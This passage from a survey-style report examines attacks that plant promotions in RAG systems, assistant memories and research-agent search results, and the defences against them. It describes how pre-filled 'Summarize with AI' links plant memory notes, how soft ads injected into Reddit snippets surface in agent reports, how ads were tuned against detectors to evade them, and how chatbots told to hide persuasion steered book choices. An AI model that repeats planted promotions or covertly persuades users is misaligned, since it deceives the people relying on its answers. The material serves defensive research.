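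De Stefano and colleagues consider the generator the last line of defence. Most of their attacks succeeded at most about 40% of the time, and ranking the planted document higher didn't reliably produce the false answer. When they planted plain false text with nothing added to help it get retrieved, 19% of responses contained only the false answer, 19% contained both answers, and 43% contained only the correct one.

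For a promoter, the answers that gave both would count as successes. The strongest attack in the same test put the user's question right before the false text. It produced only the false answer in 39% of cases and both answers in 19%, so the attacker's content appeared in 58%.

In the product tests, the generator stopped relatively few attacks, recommending 77% to 80% of the altered listings that reached it. The table shows the losses at each stage, with promotion first. Clop and Teglia's figures are for ten documents retrieved from the medical collection.

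| Goal and attack | Source | Retrieved | Reached the generator | Appeared in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion: coupon code, planted documents, Llama-3-8B | Clop and Teglia | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| Promotion: coupon code, planted documents, Vicuna-7B | Clop and Teglia | 37% | 37% | 22% |
| Promotion: coupon code, backdoored retriever, Llama-3-8B | Clop and Teglia | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| Promotion: product listing, average of seven attacks, keyword search | Yin and colleagues | 77% | 27% | 21% |
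| Promotion: product listing, average of seven attacks, vector search | Yin and colleagues | 83% | 31% | 24% |
| Promotion: product listing, three attacks written by a language model, vector search | Yin and colleagues | 94% | 60% | 49% |
| Link: Alzheimer's disease, planted documents, Vicuna-7B | Clop and Teglia | 95% | 95% | 19% |
| Hostile opinion: three triggers, Llama-3-8B | Chaudhari and colleagues | 89–96% | 89–96% | 85–96% |

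The share retrieved and the share that reached the generator are equal unless the system had a reranker. The shares in different rows are also calculated from different sets. Clop and Teglia counted all test questions on a topic, Chaudhari and colleagues counted questions that contained the trigger, and Yin and colleagues started with products already among the ten best candidates for the query.

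The product results also come from a single model, Qwen3-8B, which served as both reranker and generator. Yin and colleagues chose it partly because it is easy to attack, so a more resistant model might stop more attacks at either stage. But a model that ignored injected instructions might still recommend a product because of an ordinary but false claim in its listing.

For enforced information, the content's initial rank matters more than the choice of model. A coffee machine listing that ranks tenth for a query about coffee machines needs to move up only a few places, but it would normally not be among the candidates for a question about blood pressure. Even if an optimised hub got the listing into the candidates, the reranker would compare it with the question again. An injected instruction might cause a language-model reranker to keep the listing, but neither pipeline study tried this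 with content unrelated to the question.

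## What has been observed in deployed assistants

In the experiments described so far, the researchers planted the promotions themselves, usually in systems they had built. There is less evidence from products in everyday use, and most of it concerns attempts to influence an assistant rather than answers that changed. Security researchers at Microsoft (2026) collected real attempts and reported in February that companies were using links to plant favourable notes about themselves in the memory of people's AI assistants, a practice Microsoft calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. It aims at the same lasting influence over answers, but without a retriever or a poisoned document.

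### From a click to a saved note

Some websites put a "Summarize with AI" button beside an article. The button links to an assistant such as ChatGPT or Copilot, and most major assistants accept links that contain a ready-made prompt. Clicking the button opens the assistant, fills in the prompt and, according to Microsoft, runs it automatically. The buttons in Microsoft's report add a second request to the legitimate one for a summary, for example that the assistant remember the company as a trusted source.

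If the assistant has a memory feature and complies, it saves a note. When the user asks a question weeks later, the assistant adds the note to the prompt, and the model may favour the company in its answer. Microsoft illustrates this with an invented finance director who asks the assistant to compare cloud providers. The assistant strongly recommends one of them, and the director has forgotten clicking a summary button on a blog post.

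The assistant receives the planted request as if the user had typed it. When an attacker hides an instruction in a retrieved document, the developer can label the document as untrusted, but nothing marks a pre-filled prompt as someone else's. A user might also ask an assistant to remember a favourite source in the same words. Microsoft lists separating user instructions from external content among its safeguards, but a pre-filled prompt arrives as a user instruction. The user could notice the request, because its full text appears in the link's address and in the assistant's input box.

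Microsoft describes two other ways to get an instruction into an assistant's memory. An attacker can hide it in a document, email or web page that the user asks the assistant to process, or persuade the user to paste in a prompt containing it. The cases Microsoft found all used links, mostly behind buttons on websites and sometimes in emails.

### What Microsoft counted

Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies. (The post's introduction gives "over 50" prompts and 14 industries.) The companies included finance and health businesses, legal services, marketing agencies, recipe sites and a seller of security products. Every prompt contained wording meant to make its effect last, such as "remember" or "in future conversations". Microsoft describes all the senders as real businesses, not hackers or scammers.

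The post's sample links open Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok, and the searches it recommends to security teams also cover Gemini. Microsoft doesn't say how many of the 50 prompts targeted each assistant.

The researchers traced the practice to free public tools, including CiteMET, a code package that adds the buttons to a website. An earlier version of Microsoft's post also named AI Share URL Creator, which lets people build the links without writing code. The sellers of this idea call it an "SEO growth hack for LLMs" (SEO is search engine optimisation). Microsoft takes the similar wording of the prompts as a sign of a shared tactic rather than isolated experiments. Shared tools would also produce similar wording, so the 31 companies may not have arrived at the idea independently.

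These figures don't show how common the practice is. Microsoft doesn't report how many links it reviewed, how many emails contained each prompt or how many people clicked. A review of email would also miss buttons whose links nobody had emailed. At least fifty prompts were therefore in circulation, but that is too little evidence to support Microsoft's suggestion that the technique is "already widespread". Microsoft also sells the security software it recommends for finding the links.

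Such a link changes an answer only if someone clicks it, the assistant saves the note and later adds it to a prompt, and the model acts on it. Microsoft's count covers only the links. Its post demonstrates the saving step with a fictional website, which then appears as a trusted source in an assistant's list of memories. Microsoft doesn't measure whether any later answer changed, and its examples of harm, such as a small firm that loses its reserves in cryptocurrency, are hypothetical.

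The attempts' success also varied between assistants and over time. In multiple cases, Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour previously reported in Copilot. This suggests that some planted requests worked for a while, but a link that worked in 2025 may no longer work.

### Preference within a subject, or a mention in every answer

Most of the companies' requests were less demanding than an enforced-information attack. Microsoft prints six short prompts with the names removed. Three limit the request to a subject (event planning, cryptocurrency and finance, or security research). The other three name no subject and ask the assistant to remember a site as a source for future citations or reference. None asks it to mention the company in every answer.

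An open-ended request to treat a site as an authoritative source for all citations could lead an assistant to cite it on any subject the site covers. But the assistant would have no obvious reason to cite an event-planning site in an answer about salt. Microsoft's most aggressive examples put a complete advertisement into the assistant's memory, with a list of product features. The one Microsoft prints describes a sales platform and includes no instruction about when to mention it, so the content would probably appear mainly in answers about sales software.

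The method could be used to plant a stronger request, though. In an assistant that adds every saved note to every conversation, a planted note would cover 100% of that user's questions. Its success would depend only on the inclusion rate, which Microsoft didn't measure.

### One user's memory and everyone's documents

A planted note reaches only one user, so a company that wants to influence 200 people needs each of them to click and each of their assistants to save the note. A button on a popular page could collect those clicks without further effort, but the attack succeeds or fails separately for each person's assistant.

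A note may be harder to remove than a poisoned document because it is a copy. If the meal service took down its web page the day after the click, the note would remain, whereas a system that regularly re-indexes its sources would normally drop a document that had disappeared from them.

The two also differ in who can see the planted material. The hospital's staff can search their knowledge base and compare answers given to different patients, but a patient usually can't inspect the documents. With assistant memory, users can usually check it themselves. Microsoft says most assistants have a settings page that lists saved memories, and that Microsoft 365 Copilot lets people delete single entries or turn the feature off. But users have to think to look, and they could mistake a note that names a company as a trusted source for something they once asked for. They also have no one to compare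 answers with, because nobody else gets the same skewed ones.

Unless the assistant's provider intervenes, notes saved in 200 accounts have to be deleted from each account separately. An employer can search its email and click records for the links, as Microsoft advises, to find out who may have clicked, but that search doesn't show what each assistant saved.

### Comments on pages that research agents read

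Microsoft warns of a further risk from sites that also host comments and forums. If an assistant has learned to trust such a site, it may extend the trust to whatever strangers post there. Microsoft didn't test this, but an assistant may not need a planted note to rely on strangers' posts. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied agents that break a question into many web searches and write a report with sources. (A different Zhang led the benchmark of poisoning attacks.)

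The Cornell Tech researchers asked five such agents 176 questions on 11 topics. Two were commercial products, Gemini Deep Research and OpenAI Deep Research, and the researchers could see only which pages their reports cited. Of Gemini's 5,157 citations, 623 (12.1%) were to sites where users post the content, such as Reddit and YouTube, compared with 3 of the 748 citations from OpenAI's product.

Gemini also cited 102 user-written pages for at least two questions on the same topic, and every topic had at least one such page. A YouTube video about cancelling an Xfinity internet contract received 19 citations. An advertiser who could add text to a page like this might reach many people who asked about that topic, however they phrased the question. OpenAI's product is much less exposed by this measure, although an agent may read pages it doesn't cite.

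Zhang and colleagues tested three open-source agents, Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink, with GPT-4o-mini as the language model. They didn't try to change either product's answers, because that would have required posting false content on the live web. Their software intercepted the agents' search results. Whenever a chosen page came up, it added a short promotion for an invented product or business to the page's text before the agent received it. Otherwise, it left the results unchanged.

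In one example, the question was about Mexican restaurants near Austin, and the chosen page was a Reddit thread about food in that city. The researchers added one sentence recommending a nonexistent restaurant. Co-STORM listed the restaurant as highly recommended, alongside real ones, and cited the thread. The added sentence was a soft ad relevant to the question, as were the promotions in the other topics.

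The table shows three versions of the test. In the first two, the agents saw only search snippets of about 25 words, to which the researchers added about 13 words. In the third, the agents saw whole threads with about 130 words added at the end. Coverage here means the share of questions on the chosen topic for which the agent received the altered text.

| Altered text | Agent | Coverage within the topic | Inclusion rate | Share of all reports naming the product |
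|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snippet of one page | Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| Snippet of one page | STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| Snippet of one page | OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |
| Snippets from a whole forum | Co-STORM | 67% | 61% | 41% |
| Snippets from a whole forum | STORM | 90% | 57% | 51% |
| Snippets from a whole forum | OmniThink | 86% | 23% | 20% |
| Full text of three pages | Co-STORM | 36% | 53% | 19% |
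| Full text of three pages | STORM | 76% | 41% | 31% |
| Full text of three pages | OmniThink | 62% | 30% | 18% |

Zhang and colleagues say in their abstract that 38–51% of the generated reports contained the promotion, but their results show that this range is the inclusion rate for one altered page. The promotion appeared in 22–37% of all reports on the topic, which is still a large share for one sentence on one page. None of the three agents named the product without receiving the altered text.

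When promotions were very short, agents often cited the source without mentioning the product. In a separate test on cancelling a Comcast contract, adding about eight words to a snippet led agents to mention the product in 15% to 43% of the reports for which they had received the text, depending on the agent. With about 21 words, Co-STORM mentioned it every time and STORM did so in 89% of cases. OmniThink's rate stayed between 25% and 50% at every length. The researchers identify its bottleneck as the step that selects passages by their similarity to each section of the report.

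Inclusion rates also varied by subject. An invented roadside assistance company had rates of 45% to 100% among alternatives to the American Automobile Association, while an invented cryptocurrency investment had rates of 0% to 30%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model is more sceptical of unknown cryptocurrencies, but they didn't test this explanation.

The attacker in these tests knew more than most outsiders would, because Zhang and colleagues chose the target pages from records of the agents' searches. Anyone can obtain such records for an open-source agent by running it, but not for a commercial one. Co-STORM and STORM, which used the same search service, had only 37 recurring pages in common out of 181, so a good target page for one agent may be a poor one for another. Zhang and colleagues also assumed that the added text would stay online and that the search engine would pick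 it up, but on Reddit a moderator might delete it first.

The researchers did not attack ChatGPT or Google's AI search, although 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes the findings as applying to the agents behind tools like these. The commercial products' citations suggest that Gemini is exposed, but they don't show how often it would repeat a planted recommendation.

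### What happens when the questions vary more

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues collected 460 questions about supplements from Reddit posts, reworded them for a research agent, and tried to make Co-STORM recommend a compound that doesn't exist. This test was closer to the problem of forcing a message into answers whatever the question, because its questions were more varied than those in the main test, where each topic consisted largely of rewordings of a few questions.

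The agent received the altered text for 99 of the 460 questions, a coverage of 21.5%, and named the compound in 46 of those 99 reports, an inclusion rate of 46.5%. In the main test with one page, Co-STORM had a similar inclusion rate, 51%, but a coverage of 61%. The promotion seems to have succeeded less often mainly because the agent received the altered text less often, not because the model was less likely to repeat it. The subject had also changed, so the comparison is only suggestive. Because the questions came from Reddit, searches for them may have been unusually likely to return Reddit pages.

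All 460 questions were still about supplements, so the experiment gives no reason to expect the compound to appear in reports on other subjects. A search engine would be unlikely to return a supplement forum for those.

### Attempts reported by moderators, and an accidental success

The researchers ran the supplement test because several online communities had reported that people were posting content there to manipulate AI answers. These reports came after an early version of the paper became public. Moderators of forums about medical supplements acknowledged such attempts, and one forum changed its moderation practices in response. They described promotion related to the forum's own subject, not advertising for something unrelated.

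These reports are better evidence that people tried to manipulate assistants than that they succeeded, because a moderator can see a suspicious post but not whether an assistant later repeated it. It is also unclear from the timing whether the publicity encouraged new attempts or made moderators notice existing ones.

Some planted content can last for years. Zhang and colleagues describe an editor of Chinese Wikipedia who wrote hundreds of fake articles on Russian history that other editors did not discover for more than a decade. A promotion needs far less time to reach a search index, though it may also attract more suspicion than a history article.

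Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers that appear above its search results, once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce, based on an eleven-year-old joke on Reddit. The joke was not an attack, but it met both conditions for an attack through a document, since the system retrieved it and the generator used it. The joke was on the same topic as the answer, so the case does not show that a document can affect answers to unrelated questions.

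### How MITRE classifies the practice

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), the catalogue that contains the entry on RAG poisoning, added a category for planted notes in September 2025, several months before Microsoft's report. The category, AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080), covers lasting changes to an agent's behaviour made through the text it works from. Its Memory entry applies to notes that persist across conversations, including those that "promote the adversary's hidden agenda". That phrase could cover advertising, although the entry doesn't mention it.

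The category's other entry, Thread, covers instructions planted in a single conversation. These normally affect one user, but if several people share the conversation, such as when an agent takes part in a Slack channel, one person's message can influence the answers that colleagues get. Such an instruction would reach more people than a note in a private memory, but it would stop working when the conversation ended.

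The Reddit comments fit better under Retrieval Content Crafting (AML.T0066), which is for content written to be retrieved by users' queries and to influence those users. MITRE says the content can contain a prompt injection or stand alone, so the entry covers soft ads.

MITRE also rates each technique's maturity as "Feasible", "Demonstrated" or "Realized". In the July 2026 version, memory poisoning and RAG poisoning are both "Demonstrated", while jailbreaking is "Realized". The labels suggest that MITRE accepts that both kinds of poisoning work but had not yet recorded a real attack of either kind. Microsoft had by then reported prompts from 31 companies, but without evidence that the prompts had changed any answers. Each rating covers all uses of a technique, including data theft, so the ratings are only a rough guide to the maturity of promotional attacks.

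Neither Microsoft nor Zhang and colleagues document a live, shared RAG system that repeated a promotion in answers to unrelated questions. The links Microsoft describes target private memories, and the Cornell experiments altered search results on the researchers' own machines, with promotions that suited the question. An operator who suspected such an attack could confirm it by removing the suspected document and checking whether the promotion stopped. Outsiders don't have the logs to do this, and a company that found such a promotion in its chatbot's answers would have little reason to announce it.

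## Who notices: readers and automatic detectors

An operator will usually learn of a planted promotion only if a user complains or software flags it. Researchers have tested how well people and software spot promotion in AI answers. In nearly all of these tests, the promotion came from the chatbot's operator rather than from a poisoned document. The results are still relevant to attacks because readers can't see where a promotion came from.

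### How many readers notice

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran two experiments with 2,012 American e-book readers in total. Each participant chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 and expected to receive it. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the displayed books to be "sponsored". Some participants used a search page that put sponsored books first. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models of the time, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5.

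One version of the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. Another had instructions to persuade people to choose them. The researchers also tested a persuasive version with a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and one with instructions to hide the persuasion.

Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score in the table is the share of the books each participant named that were sponsored, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

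| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot, persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot, persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot, hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Only 22.3% of participants noticed any bias in the persuasive chatbot, and 14.6% did when it was instructed to hide the persuasion. Of the books these participants named, 80.1% were sponsored, or 68.0% when the persuasion was hidden. Most people who missed the promotion therefore hadn't suspected any bias.

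Participants in an earlier experiment were much more aware of the steering. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), 528 people in the United Kingdom discussed two novels by Haruki Murakami with GPT-4, which had instructions to favour one of the novels. About 61% noticed the steering.

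However, the researchers had told everyone that the chatbot served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others. They also offered a bonus for correct answers about the steering, and bias is easier to see when there are only two books. The study had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so it is also unclear how many people would have reported steering that wasn't there. A patient using a hospital chatbot gets no such warning, so the 22.3% is probably a better guide.

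People can also notice a brand without recognising an advertisement. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, gave 179 people a chatbot to use for writing, planning and free conversation. Each person saw no ads, unlabelled ads or labelled ads. In the groups with ads, 67% to 88% of participants noticed products or brands, but fewer thought of them as advertising. One participant saw Coursera and LinkedIn in the answers and assumed the chatbot mentioned them because they were popular and trustworthy. About half the people in the labelled groups didn't notice the "Sponsored" link.

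### Effects on choice and trust

In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, people were nearly three times as likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot tried to persuade them as when they used the search page. Listing sponsored books first in the chatbot made no significant difference. A planted promotion that produces only a neutral mention may therefore have little effect on what people buy.

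The persuasive chatbot wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others. It also described the other books flatly or with caveats. These two patterns predicted people's choices better than praise for the sponsored books did, although the researchers didn't vary them experimentally. An attacker could inject an instruction to belittle competing products in this way, but a soft ad would have to contain the criticism itself.

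Salvi and colleagues offered participants a dollar in place of the book they had chosen. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the versions. When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasive versions.

In an experiment by Werner and colleagues, about 36% of participants would have chosen the other novel if the chatbot had favoured it. The effect remained significant among participants who noticed the steering. The choices were hypothetical, since nobody bought a book.

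Unlabelled advertising can make a chatbot seem more trustworthy. Participants in the study by Tang and colleagues rated a GPT-4o chatbot as more credible and helpful when it included unlabelled ads than when it had no ads. Some mistook the advertisers' links for references. Ratings were lower when the ads were labelled. These differences are uncertain because each group had only about 30 people. A planted promotion would resemble the unlabelled ads, because an operator can't label an ad it doesn't know about.

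### Off-topic and repeated promotion

None of the three experiments tested promotion unrelated to the question or varied how often promotions appeared. Salvi et al. and Werner et al. promoted books in a single session to people choosing a book.

The chatbot built by Tang and colleagues mentioned products an average of 7.87 times per conversation, but it picked a new product whenever the subject changed. Participants therefore didn't see the same brand in answers about salt, parking and visiting hours, which could happen in an enforced-information attack.

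Some of the ads still fitted badly. While helping a teacher with a cover letter, the chatbot added a sentence about using the design platform Canva. In the groups with ads, 34 participants found the ads inconvenient in writing tasks. Another participant objected when the chatbot mentioned the same brand for the third time, and asked whether it was a "spokesbot". These reactions suggest that poor fit and repetition make promotion easier to notice, but they don't show by how much.

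Many users of an attacked system wouldn't see enough repetition to become suspicious. In the invented example where a promotion appears in 12% of answers, a user would need to ask 25 questions on average to see it three times.

Asking the chatbot wouldn't necessarily help readers notice a planted promotion. About 18 participants asked the chatbot about the advertising, and one complained that it had denied being paid to advertise. A model that repeated a planted promotion might give the same answer, which would be true because the attacker hadn't paid the operator.

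### The Touché task

Software can check every answer, including those that users accept without question. Touché, a research workshop that sets the same problem for several teams, ran a competition in 2025 with two tasks. In the first, teams received a question, relevant passages and a product, and had to write an answer with a hidden ad for the product. In the second, they had to detect whether an answer contained an ad.

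The results use two measures. Recall is the share of ads that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged answers that really contain an ad. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

For the writing task, the organisers ran a detector that the teams hadn't seen, and the team whose ads it flagged least often won. *TeamCMU at Touché* (Kim, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) reprints the official results: the detector flagged 99.6% of the ads from the organisers' own simple system and 72.1% of the winner's.

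In the detection task, the best of 16 entries had an F1 score of 0.773, with a recall of 75.8% and a precision of 78.8%. The next three had precision of about 95% or more but missed over half of the ads. One entry found every ad, but its precision was 30.5%, roughly what it would get by flagging every answer. Its F1 score was 0.467, and half of the entries scored no higher.

An advertiser can use a detector to make ads harder to detect, as Kim and colleagues' system shows. For each question, a language model wrote ten versions of the answer with the ad, the team's own detector scored them, and the system submitted the one that looked least like an ad. This cut the share of ads that the team's detector caught from about 90% to 49%. The method was much less effective against the organisers' detector, which the team couldn't consult and which still caught 85.8% of the ads.

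An attacker who plants documents has less control over the final answer, because the victim's generator writes it. The attacker could test drafts of a document on a stand-in system, as *MIRAGE* does for false answers, but couldn't choose among the answers that users see.

The same study shows that a detector's score can be misleading. A detector trained on an earlier collection of ads was about 98% accurate on other answers from that collection, but it caught only 33% to 35% of the ads that the team's system wrote without any selection. Similarly, Dutta, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), who won both tasks, report detection scores of 0.99 to 1.00 in the abstract of *IU-NLP at Touché*, well above their official score of 0.773. They may have measured the higher scores on answers similar to the training data.

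### When the style and the writing model change

Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness systematically in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*. They started with 6,220 answers from AI search engines such as Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot, mostly to commercial questions. Language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, had inserted ads into 1,904 of them, and the other 4,316 had no ads.

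The researchers then had models rewrite the ads in four styles. An overt ad promotes the product openly, while a covert one might mention it as one option among several. A rational ad gives reasons such as price or battery life, and an emotional one appeals to feelings such as joy or fear. Both the older models and a newer group (GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano, two Llama 4 models and gpt-oss-120b) wrote ads in each style. The newer models also wrote ads from the original prompts, for a total of nine new test sets. The products, questions and surrounding answers stayed the same.

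The seven detectors learned only from ads that the older models wrote with the original prompts. Three examine pairs of sentences and two label tokens. The last two, a random forest and a support vector machine (SVM), are simpler programs that could run on a phone. The table shows the share of ads each detector caught.

| Detector | Original ads | Newer models, original prompts | Newer models, overt emotional | Newer models, overt rational | Newer models, covert emotional | Newer models, covert rational |
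|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM, sentence pairs | 94% | 87% | 93% | 81% | 71% | 63% |
| MPNet, sentence pairs | 93% | 90% | 95% | 81% | 74% | 59% |
| ModernBERT, sentence pairs | 98% | 96% | 99% | 94% | 90% | 81% |
| BERT, tokens | 98% | 98% | 99% | 97% | 93% | 91% |
| ModernBERT, tokens | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| Random forest | 91% | 72% | 71% | 67% | 43% | 43% |
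| SVM | 81% | 70% | 72% | 63% | 55% | 51% |

MiniLM caught 1,785 of the 1,904 original ads but only 1,355 of the covert emotional ads by newer models. Heineking and colleagues measure the loss with an odds ratio, which compares the ratio of caught to missed ads in the two sets:

$$\frac{1355/549}{1785/119} \approx 0.165$$

The odds of catching an ad therefore fell to about a sixth of their original value, mostly because of the change of style. MiniLM caught 80% of the covert emotional ads that the older models wrote and 87% of the ads that the newer models wrote from the original prompts.

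Overt ads were easier to catch than covert ones in all 28 comparisons, significantly so in 26. Emotional ads were significantly easier to catch than rational ones in 20 of 28 comparisons, perhaps because an emotional appeal needs extra words that a detector can recognise.

The ModernBERT token detector hardly lost any accuracy. On its worst set, it missed only 22 of the 1,904 ads. It was worse at marking exactly which words belonged to the ad, which an ad blocker must do to remove the ad without damaging the rest of the answer. Its F1 score for this was 0.80 on the original ads and 0.69 on covert rational ads by newer models.

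False alarms also matter, because promotions would be much rarer in most real systems than in this test, where 31% of answers contained one. Suppose 100 of a hospital chatbot's 10,000 daily answers contained a covert emotional ad. At the rates in this study, MiniLM would catch about 71 of them and wrongly flag about 100 other answers. The ModernBERT token detector would catch about 99 and wrongly flag about 23.

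### From advertisements to attacks

These detection rates may not apply to an enforced-information attack. The products in the study by Heineking and colleagues came from sponsored search results for the same questions, so the ads were generally relevant. A coupon code for a meal service might be easier to spot in an answer about parking. An abrupt change of subject might also stand out to the sentence-pair detectors, which were trained to judge whether one sentence naturally follows another. But most detectors in the study did worse on ads unlike their training examples, and none of those examples was deliberately off-topic. A fair test would need answers with both relevant and off-topic promotions.

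The ads may also have been easier to detect because the researchers used a language model to insert each one into a finished answer, and a detector could have learned to recognise signs of the insertion. In an attack through a poisoned document, the generator writes the promotion and the rest of the answer together. Heineking and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply only to ads inserted after the answer was written.

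### The same brand across many answers

All of these detectors evaluate one answer at a time, so they score the tenth mention of a meal service the same as the first. An operator could find the repetition by using software to extract the company names from a day's answers, grouping the answers by subject, and looking for names that appear across more subjects than usual.

Even infrequent promotion could stand out. Suppose a brand normally appears in one in 1,000 answers, and the operator checks 1,000 answers to unrelated questions. If an attack promotes the brand in 1% of them, the operator will find about ten mentions where one would be normal. If mentions occur independently, the chance of ten or more without an attack is about one in nine million. An operator who checked 1,000 brands in each sample would get a false alarm about once in 9,000 samples.

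Repetition could also make up for a weak detector. A detector that catches 43% of ads, as the random forest did with covert ads, would miss all ten only 0.4% of the time if its errors were independent. The real figure is probably higher, because the generator may repeat similar wording that the detector keeps missing.

Some names recur for good reasons, such as a hospital's own pharmacy, so an operator counting mentions would need a list of exceptions or a count from before the suspected attack. An attacker could promote a brand less often or spread the promotion over several brands, but each brand would then get less exposure. Promotion confined to one topic would be harder to find by counting, because a meal service that appears only in answers about diet may look like an ordinary recommendation. If the promotion is in one user's assistant memory, the provider would have to count mentions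 within that account.

Neither the Touché task nor the study by Heineking and colleagues tested detectors on groups of answers, so it is unclear how well counting would work on real traffic. Counting also works only after some users have seen the promotion, whereas a check of the knowledge base could find the document before it affects an answer.

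## Trials of defences

An operator can act against a planted promotional document before it enters the knowledge base, while it is in the index, when the retriever ranks it, when the generator reads it, or after users have seen the resulting answer. Researchers have done little work on protecting the knowledge base. Xu and colleagues count 42 attacks that start by planting content there, but only 4 of the 56 defences in their survey act mainly there.

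### Limiting who can add documents

If a hospital indexes only files its own staff have approved, outsiders have few ways to plant content. An insider could still add a file, and a reviewer could approve a well-written, subtle ad. The approach takes staff time and keeps the collection small, and a system that searches the open web can't use it.

An operator who needs outside material can limit a hub's coverage by keeping that material in a separate collection and searching it only for certain questions. If 2% of the hospital's queries go to a collection of letters and forms from strangers, a hub in that collection can't have more than 2% coverage, however well the attacker has built it. This limit holds only if the software sends each query to the right collection.

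Surveys usually use "access control" to mean rules about who can read documents, not who can add them. Xu and colleagues group it with confidentiality because it decides which users may see which documents. Such rules don't stop anyone from adding a document that every user is allowed to read.

### Counting how often each document comes up

An operator can look for hubs by running a varied set of test queries and counting how often the retriever returns each document. Suppose the knowledge base holds $N = 100{,}000$ documents and the retriever returns $k = 5$ of them for each of $n = 1{,}000$ queries. The average number of appearances per document is

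$$\frac{nk}{N} = \frac{1{,}000 \times 5}{100{,}000} = 0.05$$

A document that appears 300 times is retrieved for 30% of the test queries, which is 6,000 times the average. Some ordinary documents are natural hubs, so the threshold for suspicion has to be well above the average. In the image experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the most popular unaltered photograph came first about 20 times as often as the average one, and the altered image over 4,000 times as often.

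Comparing a document's count with the average is misleading when the count is low. The results contain only 5,000 places, so at least 95,000 of the 100,000 documents never appear, and a document that appears even once has 20 times the average count. A leaflet on parking would appear three times, or 60 times the average, if three of the queries were about parking.

Low counts matter because a promotion may be limited to one topic. If that topic makes up 10 of the 1,000 test queries and the retriever returns a planted document for 30% of them, the document appears only about three times, like the parking leaflet. The operator therefore also has to sample by topic, for instance with 100 queries on each of 50 topics. The planted document would then appear about 30 times within its topic.

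A good leaflet on the same subject might appear just as often, so the operator can use the count only to decide which documents to read first. Reading the ten most frequent for each of the 50 topics means reading at most 500 documents instead of 100,000.

The computation is fast. At the speeds Chen and colleagues measured with 500,000 documents, 1,000 queries would take about 70 seconds with exhaustive comparison and under a second with an HNSW index. The operator should use the live system's search method, because exhaustive and HNSW searches can return different documents, and should repeat the count whenever new documents are added.

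Such a count should catch at least one published attack. In *Glue pizza and eat rocks*, Zhao, Moraffah and colleagues (2024) planted five documents to be retrieved for questions they didn't know in advance, using documents from a knowledge base as stand-ins for those questions. On Natural Questions, the retriever returned planted content for 87% of queries. If that means at least one of the five documents each time, each would appear, on average, at least 170 times or so in 1,000 similar test queries, a coverage of at least 17%. The attackers didn't need to know the exact knowledge base either, since documents built with one collection still had retrieval rates of 70% to 77% in others.

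An attacker could stay below the threshold by spreading the promotion over more documents. Each UniC-RAG text had to cover only about five of 500 questions. Even if it were retrieved as often for new questions, it would appear about ten times in 1,000 queries, and a hospital's general information page might well appear more often. The operator could respond by grouping documents that share a company name, link or coupon code and counting each group as one. A document that is retrieved only when a query contains a trigger, as in *Phantom*, would still go undetected unless the test queries happened to include that trigger.

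### A filter that looks for the opposite pattern

The filter that Arzanipour and colleagues describe removes documents retrieved for only a few queries, so it would let through a hub, which is retrieved for many. They credit the filter to *Glue pizza and eat rocks*, a paper by Zhen Tan and others.

Zhao and colleagues mainly present an attack, but they also test two simple defences, paraphrasing and removing duplicate text. Without a defence, the attack succeeded for 86.5% of queries on Natural Questions and 84.2% on MS MARCO. Paraphrasing reduced these rates to 83.1% and 82.1%, and removing duplicates reduced them to 76.0% and 73.5%. The researchers didn't adapt the attack to either defence. An attacker who planted five differently worded documents might be less affected by duplicate removal.

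These success rates measure unsafe responses, not promotions. Yet the paper names "enforced information" as one of the attacker's two goals, more than a year before Arzanipour and colleagues described it, and gives the example of a brand that appears in answers to unrelated questions. The only result it shows for that goal is a case in which a user asks for a party plan and gets one built around McDonald's.

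The narrow-support filter would be a poor defence against this attack even if built, because documents with 17% coverage don't have narrow support. It could also remove many legitimate documents. In the audit example, at least 95% of the documents never appear and many others appear only a few times, so narrow support is normal for a specialised document. Arzanipour and colleagues give no threshold or test results.

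In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, changing the retriever had a larger effect than either defence. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded for more than 80% of queries with Contriever, about 50% with Contriever-ms and about 20% with ANCE. On MS MARCO, it almost never succeeded with ANCE. However, an operator who switches retrievers has to encode every document again, and an attacker may plant more texts, as in the UniC-RAG attack on DPR.

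### Comparing rankings in both directions

Defences at the ranking stage examine only the documents retrieved for the current question. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BiRD*, start from the observation that an attacker who plants several documents for one question places them all close to that question, and therefore close to each other. Their method first retrieves the 20 best documents for the question. It then uses each of those documents as a query and retrieves another list. If a document's own list closely matches the list for the question, the method treats the document as suspect. The score is

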